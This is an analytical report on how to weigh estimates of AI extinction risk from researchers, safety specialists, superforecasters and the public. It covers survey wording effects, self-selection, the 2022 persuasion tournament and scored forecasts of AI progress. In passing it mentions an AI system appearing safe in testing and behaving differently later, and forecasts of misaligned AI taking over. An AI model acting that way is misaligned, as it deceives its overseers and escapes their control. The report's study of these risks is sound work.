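Public estimates by individual specialists are also hard to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

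Self-selection can produce high estimates among AI safety researchers even if none of them has learned anything from working in the field. Suppose that of 10,000 researchers, 1,000 think the risk is 25% and 9,000 think it is 3%, so the average is 5.2%. If 5% of the first group take up safety work but only 0.1% of the second do, the field will have 50 people who say 25% and nine who say 3%. Its median estimate will be 25% and its mean about 22%. Surveying more safety specialists wouldn't correct this, because their opinion on this question brought them into the field.

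This problem is worse for AI risk than for many other subjects, because few people would spend their careers trying to prevent AI from causing human extinction if they thought there was almost no chance of that happening. People can become volcanologists without believing that an eruption is likely, since everyone agrees that volcanoes erupt.

An audience can be self-selected in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a version of the basic AI Impacts question at a Harvard event. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023, though the wording and answer format also differed slightly.

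Selection can also make AI researchers in general too optimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who believe in the field's potential. These people could expect faster progress than outsiders do and be less willing to think their own work is dangerous.

### Three explanations for specialists' concern

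The link between knowledge and concern has at least three possible explanations. Learning about AI risk may make people more worried because the arguments are good. People who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it. Or people who join a community of worried specialists may adopt its opinions.

Only the first would justify giving specialists extra weight. The third would also mean that their agreement counts for little, because even a large group that shares most of its evidence is only slightly more informative than one forecaster.

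Existing surveys asked people once, or a few minutes apart, and can't tell these explanations apart. Other data could:

| Data | If knowledge raises concern | If worried people seek knowledge | If communities share opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates before and after entering the field | Rise after entry | Already high before | Rise after entry |
| Random assignment to study the best arguments on both sides, alone | Rise | Little change | Little change |
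| Random assignment to discussion groups with different views but the same reading | Similar in every group | Little change | Move towards the group's view |
| Accuracy on related questions with known answers | Better than other people's | No better | No better |

Fellowship programmes could supply the first kind of data cheaply by asking every applicant for an estimate, then asking both accepted and rejected applicants again a few years later. If a programme had more good applicants than places and chose among them by lottery, the comparison would be close to an experiment. It still wouldn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of new colleagues, which is why the second and third rows matter.

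All three explanations are probably true to some extent. Researchers who had thought more about the subject differed only slightly from those who had thought less, so knowledge can have had only a modest effect across the profession. Selection almost certainly explains some of the gap between the estimates of ordinary researchers and safety leaders. But people who became worried after studying the subject may have been right to, and discounting their estimates entirely would discard whatever they learned.

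### How reliable the answers are

The questions about timing show how much wording can matter. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

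Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. The people asked about occupations had first considered four jobs, such as surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated, which may have made them think of the hardest cases. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The halfway date is well before 2100 in one version and after 2100 in the other, so someone estimating the risk of extinction this century could get very different results from the two.

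Forecasts also differed depending on which way the question was asked. Half the participants gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest gave the chance that it would happen within specified numbers of years. For machines that can do every task, the first method gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second gave a 50% chance within 34 years. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

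The surveys are still useful despite these problems. Averaging over several wordings removes some of the error, and a median of 5% or 10% on every extinction question shows that concern is common among AI researchers. But the answers aren't precise enough to distinguish, say, a 3% risk from an 8% risk.

Some of the forecasts can now be checked. Researchers in the 2023 survey estimated when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage the task within a year if it chose to. They gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They gave building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model at least a 50% chance by 2028. AI agents could do both by late 2026, which is consistent with those forecasts or slightly ahead of them.

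AI advanced in mathematics much earlier than researchers expected. Of the survey's 39 tasks, they placed solving a long-standing open problem furthest away, and the date by which they gave it a 50% chance was later than 2047. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve such a problem or produce publishable theorems of its own. Nine months after the survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided that proof, whereas the survey's task specified no further human input. But OpenAI's collection of mathematics manuscripts from October 2026 seems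 to meet that condition, since Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem.

Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Respondents in 2023 predicted later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys. One large surprise also doesn't prove poor calibration, because events that a well-calibrated group considers unlikely will sometimes happen. The successes in mathematics share a cause, so they count as fewer surprises than there were successes. Still, this forecast was about AI's capabilities, where AI researchers should have the greatest advantage.

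### Three kinds of expertise

"AI expert" can mean someone who is good at building AI, someone who has studied how it could cause a catastrophe, or someone who is good at forecasting its development. The 2023 survey selected people for their expertise in building AI. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. Field's safety researchers and most of the summit's attendees have studied how AI could cause a catastrophe. None of these surveys selected people for forecasting skill.

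Each kind of expert helps with a different part of the question. Someone who builds AI may know which obstacles are likely to delay its progress. A safety specialist may know how a system could appear safe in testing and behave differently later, or why a proposed safeguard would fail. A forecaster may know how often experts predict disasters that don't happen, and how to turn conflicting arguments into a probability. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out, as a comparison, that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. By the same reasoning, a cybersecurity expert may be bad at estimating how many companies hackers will break into next year.

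Future surveys could measure respondents' forecasting skill by adding a dozen questions that resolve within a year, then compare the extinction estimates of accurate and inaccurate forecasters. If the accurate ones were more worried, even among people with similar jobs who had read similar material, that would support their concern in a way that their job titles can't.

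## The 2022 existential risk tournament

Unlike those surveys, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included people chosen for their forecasting skill. They made up about half the participants and answered the same questions as the specialists, and the organisers had the two groups argue about the answers for four months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the tournament online from June to October 2022. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

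### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some accounts swap the two numbers. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, or studied existential risk in general. Everyone forecast the chances of extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. The economist Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), puts the total at 59 questions and says participants typically spent dozens of hours on them.

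Karger described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and everyone revised again.
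4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

At every stage, people also wrote explanations, which came to more than five million words.

The organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners got cash prizes. For shorter-range questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards people for saying what they really believe.

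A bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate participants, so on the long-range questions they also predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, and were paid more for closer predictions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call this reciprocal scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Its main advantage is that people learn within days how well they predicted another group's forecasts. But the tournament's headline figures are participants' own beliefs, which they reported separately and without a direct reward for accuracy.

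### What the two groups forecast

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000. For each specific risk, the experts are specialists in that risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
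| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |

The sample of AI experts had only about 30 people. The 95% confidence interval for their median forecast for AI extinction runs from 0.49% to 10%, while the superforecasters' runs from 0.10% to 0.75%. A group of about 15 experts on existential risk in general gave a median of 4.75%, with an interval of 1.9% to 14%. These intervals show how much a median might change with a different sample of similar people, not how unsure each person was or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

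Even so, they make the eightfold gap look much less precise. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, AI experts in general could be from 1.3 to about 50 times as worried as superforecasters in general.

Many teams discussed how hard it would be to kill everyone. One pointed out that about ten thousand people are thought to live in uncontacted tribes, which is twice the threshold for extinction. But this argument can't explain much of the gap between the groups, who mostly disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe was. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, so they roughly agreed on how often a catastrophe would end in extinction.

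In relative terms, the gap between experts and superforecasters was also nearly as wide for nuclear extinction as for AI extinction, so its cause may have little to do with AI. Perhaps people who study a disaster for years come to overrate it, or perhaps superforecasters underrate disasters that have never happened. But experts don't exaggerate every small probability. Karger points out that the two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural causes, for which the geological record provides a base rate.

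The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high probabilities for AI risk tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks. They may see the world as fragile in general, in which case their AI forecasts partly reflect that view and not just their knowledge of AI. They may also expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

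Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the experts' median had fallen to 3% and the superforecasters' to 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by only 18% in log odds. The superforecasters had moved further from the experts' starting estimate.

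Karger puts little weight even on this change. News about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, which is hard to believe because the experts had been arguing in teams. About half the experts also dropped out, and if the more worried ones were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

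The format gets some of the blame. Karger read exchanges in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 10%, and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, after which the discussion went no further. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained about slow comment threads among a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates. One said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. There were also 59 questions, so few participants can have examined any of them in depth.

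Karger and colleagues (2025) suspect that people become less disciplined when feedback is far off, and they cite two findings in support. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried others would be about the long run.

The first finding can be read more charitably, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people at most kinds of work can agree with everyone else about 2024 and still disagree about 2100. The overestimates are harder to defend, though people who worry about AI may know many others who worry about it too.

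The two sides were fairly close on how capable AI would become. Experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected it by 2060. They were much further apart on AI's effects on the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Superforecasters were also more optimistic that people would learn to align AI with human values, and that regulation or caution would keep dangerous systems out of use.

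A survey after the tournament allows a rough test of how much timing mattered. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour would arrive by 2070.

| | AI extinction, no assumption | Extinction, assuming such AI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

Both groups became more worried, but the gap in log odds shrank by only about a sixth. Most of the disagreement would apparently have remained even if everyone had agreed on the date. Only 23 AI experts answered, and the version of the question with the assumption covered extinction from any cause, so the exact fraction means little. Still, the small change helps explain why arguments about progress in AI persuaded so few people. The main dispute was over how societies would cope with a technology that didn't exist yet,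 and by October 2022 neither side had evidence that could settle it.

### Combining 0.38% and 3%

If a government has only the two medians for AI extinction, it could take their simple mean, which is 1.69%, or the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 1.07%. Giving the experts 80% of the weight in log odds raises the 1.07% to 2.0%.

The table adds the effect of extremizing by a factor of 1.5 from two possible starting points.

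| Weight on experts | Weighted average | Extremized from 50% | Extremized from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.58% | 0.04% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 1.07% | 0.11% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 0.29% | 8.4% |

Raising the experts' weight from 20% to 80% makes the weighted average about three and a half times as large. Changing the prior from 50% to 0.1% makes the extremized figure about thirty times as large, whichever weight the government uses. Even moving all the weight from one group to the other would change the average only eightfold. The choice of prior can therefore matter much more than the weight given to the experts.

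A prior of 50% is hard to defend, because almost nobody, before hearing the arguments, thinks extinction this century is as likely as not. But it isn't obvious what should replace it, and the choice largely determines the answer. With equal weights, a prior of 1% leaves the answer at 1.1%, while a prior of 0.004%, the figure both groups gave for natural causes, produces 15%, five times the experts' median.

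It may be best not to extremize at all, since participants had spent months reading each other's arguments and had little private evidence left to combine. Without extremizing, the choice of prior doesn't affect the combined forecast.

Pooling the individual forecasts instead of the medians causes other problems. The highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Some participants also answered exactly 0% to some of the extinction questions, and a single zero makes the geometric mean of the odds zero, whatever the other forecasts are. The median avoids this but ignores how far apart the other forecasts are.

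Karger also objects to assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or both too low. He recommends checking any decision against each estimate. If both lead to the same choice, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. It mattered a great deal in Clancy's study of whether faster science is worth the added danger.

### The case for each group

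Superforecasters have track records in forecasting, which almost no AI expert has. They are used to asking how often comparable predictions came true, and many of them noticed that people had been promising human-level AI for decades. An AI takeover would also involve armies, governments and supply chains, and a software engineer may know less about these than a well-read generalist. Superforecasters also had less of a personal stake in the conclusion than people who work on preventing these disasters.

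But those records cover forecasts up to two years ahead, and Karger says most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. The probabilities in dispute here are far lower.

Experts deserve more weight than superforecasters if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it. Base rates are much less useful when there has never been a comparable technology. A superforecaster who classes AI with overhyped inventions and an expert who compares it to the arrival of a more capable species are both using precedents. Their track records are little help in judging which precedent fits, and knowing how to train a model doesn't settle it either.

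The tournament's shorter-range results have not shown which side is right about long-range risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the shorter-range questions and their long-range estimates of risk.

### Predicting what others will say

Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the superforecasters. The people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure had a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

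An experiment by Karger and his collaborators provides some support for the method. They split 1,500 members of the public into three groups that forecast the same short-range questions. One group had no incentive, one was paid for accuracy, and one was paid for matching superforecasters' forecasts. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

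However, superforecasters took the lead in the tournament because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they would know what their colleagues think whether or not their colleagues are right.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do. If a worried participant guesses that superforecasters will say 5% and an unworried one guesses 0.5%, the unworried one scores better, because the superforecasters' answer was close to 0.5%. If the superforecasters had been worried, the worried participants would have scored better for the same reason.

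In their 2022 design paper, Karger and colleagues advise treating reciprocal scores as imperfect proxies and trusting them only where they help reduce noise or bias or predict real outcomes. Nobody can run that check on forecasts for 2100. A high reciprocal score is a reason to think someone understands the other side's position, but it is weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Who took part and what they saw

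Karger says the experts were a convenience sample, possibly younger than most people's idea of an expert. The organisers wrote to laboratories, universities and think tanks and asked their own contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity, so this difference alone could have raised the experts' median.

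Other kinds of selection could have biased the forecasts in either direction. The most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to spend months on the tournament. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

During the tournament, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the final medians, because those who stayed changed their views little. This reasoning holds only if the people who left had similar views to those who stayed.

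The quality of effort also varied. Participants described teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. One forecaster estimated that fewer than 100 humans will live in the future. A few absurd answers usually have little effect on a median, but many careless ones can distort it.

The background material for the AI questions may also have influenced the forecasts. It listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were 5%. The general existential risk experts gave 4.75%, which could be a coincidence. One participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the most extreme respectable answer and stayed below it. If so, the list lowered some estimates. But superforecasters saw the same list and gave 0.38%, so it can't have been the main cause of the gap between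 the two groups unless experts were much more suggestible.

### Answers that depend on the format

The most troubling result came when the organisers asked similar questions of 912 college graduates outside the tournament. Their medians fell between those of the two groups, at 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI.

The near-millionfold drop mentioned earlier came in a follow-up survey. The organisers first showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages.

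| Median for 2100 | Percentage | "1 in X", with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The second survey changed both the examples and the format, so it doesn't show which had more effect. It also doesn't show that the lower answers are better. When the organisers later removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to express that.

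Examples can sometimes help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, and Karger said the actual figure was about one in 50,000. He hopes to find out whether examples help in general by testing people on rare events with known frequencies.

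The change of format would probably have swayed tournament participants less than it swayed the public, since superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and most of the experts already had views on the subject. But even if it had affected them only 16% as strongly as the public on a logarithmic scale, it would have cut their estimates about eightfold, as much as the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. As of September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the second format on either group.

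The nearer forecasts give another reason for suspicion, because the groups were furthest apart, in relative terms, where the numbers were smallest. For AI extinction by 2050, the AI experts' median was 1.1% and the superforecasters' was 0.03%, a ratio of 37. For 2030, the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. Some of this gap may reflect real disagreement about how soon AI could become dangerous, but some may only reflect how comfortable forecasters were giving very small probabilities.

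### Skilled forecasters who were worried

Some forecasters with good records gave higher figures. In 2022, the forecasting team Samotsvety, most of whose members earned their places through strong results on public forecasting platforms, put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25%. Eleven people took part, and their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The team dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds for the rest.

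Samotsvety forecast AI takeover rather than human extinction, and an AI could take control of the world and leave most people alive. The question also assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before sufficiently advanced AI arrived. These differences can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts, because a 25% chance of takeover is consistent with a 0.38% chance of extinction only if about one takeover in 66 ends with humanity dying out.

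Selection may account for more of it. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, and several were closely involved in effective altruism. The five who had not been closely involved before joining gave 14%, which is still high. Most of the team had also read, or at least skimmed, philosopher Joe Carlsmith's long report on power-seeking AI and discussed it section by section over several weeks, and about five had some expertise in AI. The team members were generalists who had studied the specialists' arguments in more depth than most tournament participants could. Either studying the arguments at length persuades good forecasters, or the good forecasters who do so were already inclined to believe them.

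A much larger crowd has since also come closer to the experts' estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, Metaculus users gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Those users had seen more than three years of AI progress after the tournament, and the site lets anyone forecast, whatever their record.

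## Forecasts of AI progress that have been scored

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI have become possible to score since 2022. Unlike the political tournaments, they test AI specialists on their own subject. Most of them concern how fast AI improves, and people disagree about whether someone who misjudged the pace has also misjudged the danger.

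### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test how well AI interprets videos and how well it recognises images altered to fool it. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, gave probability distributions for the best score at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

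The forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasts. AI did somewhat better than expected on videos and somewhat worse on altered images.

The forecasters' miss on MATH was partly due to timing. Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

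Forecasters with a special interest in AI did no better. Steinhardt had paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The score AI reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, who had a good general forecasting record and later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast MATH less accurately than the Hypermind crowd.

Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers would have done even worse, though he had no registered forecasts to check. Even the crowd's predictions had seemed aggressive to him, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because AI was so far from solving it. A commenter on his post noted that scores on Lambada, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, a precedent that could have helped everyone make better forecasts.

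Before the second round, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group making his own forecasts, which he published in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had identified most sources of improvement but forgot that newer models would train on more data. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, although they had an extra month and Steinhardt had publicly argued that their median of 72.5% was too low.

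Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, also compared the two groups in the 2022 tournament. They had forecast scores for 2024, which was still to come, so he used the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 as a stand-in for the truth. Metaculus gave the following chances, each of which would be 5% for a well-calibrated group:

| Group | MATH above the group's 95th percentile | MMLU above the group's 95th percentile |
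|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

Both groups had been too sure that progress would be slow. The AI experts looked better, even though their ranges were narrower. Steinhardt's median for MATH was almost the same as theirs (80.7% and 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a score above that. He credits practice at calibration for the difference. His overall ranking put Metaculus and himself roughly level, then the AI experts, then the tournament's superforecasters, with Hypermind last. The ranking is shaky because it covers only two benchmarks and uses a stand-in for half the results, and because Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts.

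He was surprised that the experts did so well. He suspects it was because they put in more effort. His earlier, lower opinion of experts came from hallway conversations, whereas this time they had written down numbers and could earn a little money for being right. Experts who volunteer forecasts may also be better forecasters than those who don't. If effort does explain the result, a quick survey answer from an AI researcher deserves less weight than a forecast the same person has worked on.

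### Four surprises from the 2022 tournament

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published its scores for the tournament's 38 resolved questions. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to four AI results. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the last row is about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

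| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

All four results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. By Bayes' theorem, someone who starts out trusting two groups equally should then weight them in proportion to the probabilities they gave to what happened. After the MATH result alone, the weights are 2.3 to 1 in the experts' favour.

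The four results all came from rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated one would probably underestimate the others. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that is only appropriate if the results are independent. If they amount to a single surprise, the geometric mean of the ratios, about 2.8 to 1, is a fairer figure.

The last column below uses the resulting weights to average the two groups' median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100, which are 3% and 0.38%.

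| Number of independent surprises | Odds in the experts' favour | Weight on experts | Extinction forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 74% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 89% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 65 | 98% | 3.0% |

Treating the results as one surprise already gives the experts three-quarters of the weight. Raising the odds in their favor from 3 to 1 to 65 to 1 changes the extinction forecast much less than it changes the odds, because a weighted mean can't exceed the experts' own 3%. The table also depends on the strong assumption that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over fully to forecasting extinction.

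These odds are only illustrative, because they use group averages. Suppose one member of a two-person group gave each of four results a 40% chance and the other gave each 2%. The group's average for each result is 21%, and multiplying the four averages gives the whole set a 0.19% chance. But if each member treated the results as independent, the first gave the whole set a 2.56% chance and the second almost none, for an average of 1.28%. The group therefore deserves nearly seven times as much credit as the first calculation gives it. An accurate calculation would need each person's forecasts and some idea of how they thought the questions were connected.

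The Olympiad result also involved luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a different set of problems, the models might not have won gold. Luck can't have changed the date of the gold by much, though, since several AI systems got perfect scores a year later, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Leaving out the Olympiad reduces the ratio from 65:1 to 17:1.

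The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed the same way of assigning credit before anyone knew the outcome. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 at 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. A gold would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. A reader objected that doubling was far too much and 5% would be more reasonable. Christiano largely agreed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question.

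He also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under a rule for picking that problem in advance. AI didn't solve it by the deadline but did the following summer. That forecast looks fine when scored alone, which is a good reason not to judge anyone's view of AI by one question.

### The other 34 questions

Those four questions favour whoever expected the most from AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, even though the experts were forecasting in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

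This is compatible with a clear lead for the experts on the four AI results. If each had been a yes-or-no question on which the groups gave the probabilities in the table, the experts' Brier scores would have been better by a total of 0.94. The superforecasters could have offset that by scoring 0.028 better on each of the other 34 questions.

Climate technology is one area where superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

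The climate experts were different people from the AI experts, so these errors don't count directly against anyone's forecasts of AI. But in both fields the specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. Some of the AI experts' lead may therefore come from general optimism about their own field, which makes forecasts more accurate when the field advances quickly for a few years. Experts with real insight would also be able to predict what will stall. Steinhardt's contest had one such case, the altered images, but a proper test would need many questions where progress was slower than most people expected.

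Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing whose forecasts to use. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, while the gap between the best and worst groups was less than a fifth of that. Some knowledge or skill still mattered, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

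Even the crowd's median didn't beat a formula that extended existing trends, and individual forecasters also didn't beat a rule of always predicting no change. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's political experts had also done worse than similar rules. Someone who wants a forecast of AI for the next two or three years should probably start with the trend and then ask specialists for reasons to depart from it.

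### Accuracy and long-run worry

Accuracy on the near-term questions has not shown whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

A study of 169 people could miss a weak correlation. The standard error is about 0.08, so the study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.21 or more. Scores on 38 questions also depend partly on luck, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is. If 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, for example, the observed correlation would be about 0.55 (√0.3) times the true one.

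On that assumption, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and worry would appear as 0.22, and the study would probably have found it. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.11, and the study would have missed it about 70% of the time. Many participants dropped out or answered only some of the questions, so the real chance of detecting either correlation was probably lower. The result is decent evidence against a strong link in either direction, but a modest one could easily exist.

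The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI with questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. A participant who foresaw AI's progress but misjudged hydrogen would get a middling score, although the AI forecasts are more relevant to AI risk. Scoring only the AI questions would solve this, but it would leave only a handful of closely related results.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. It would take about 26 independent questions like this one, all resolving "no", to cancel out a single "yes". Forecasters who give low probabilities to dramatic events can therefore be right for years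 and gain very little on those who give higher ones.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. They were mostly junior AI professionals who followed the survey's organisers online. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, as the AI Impacts surveys define it, by 2030, and three-quarters thought the chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes was above 10%.

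| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
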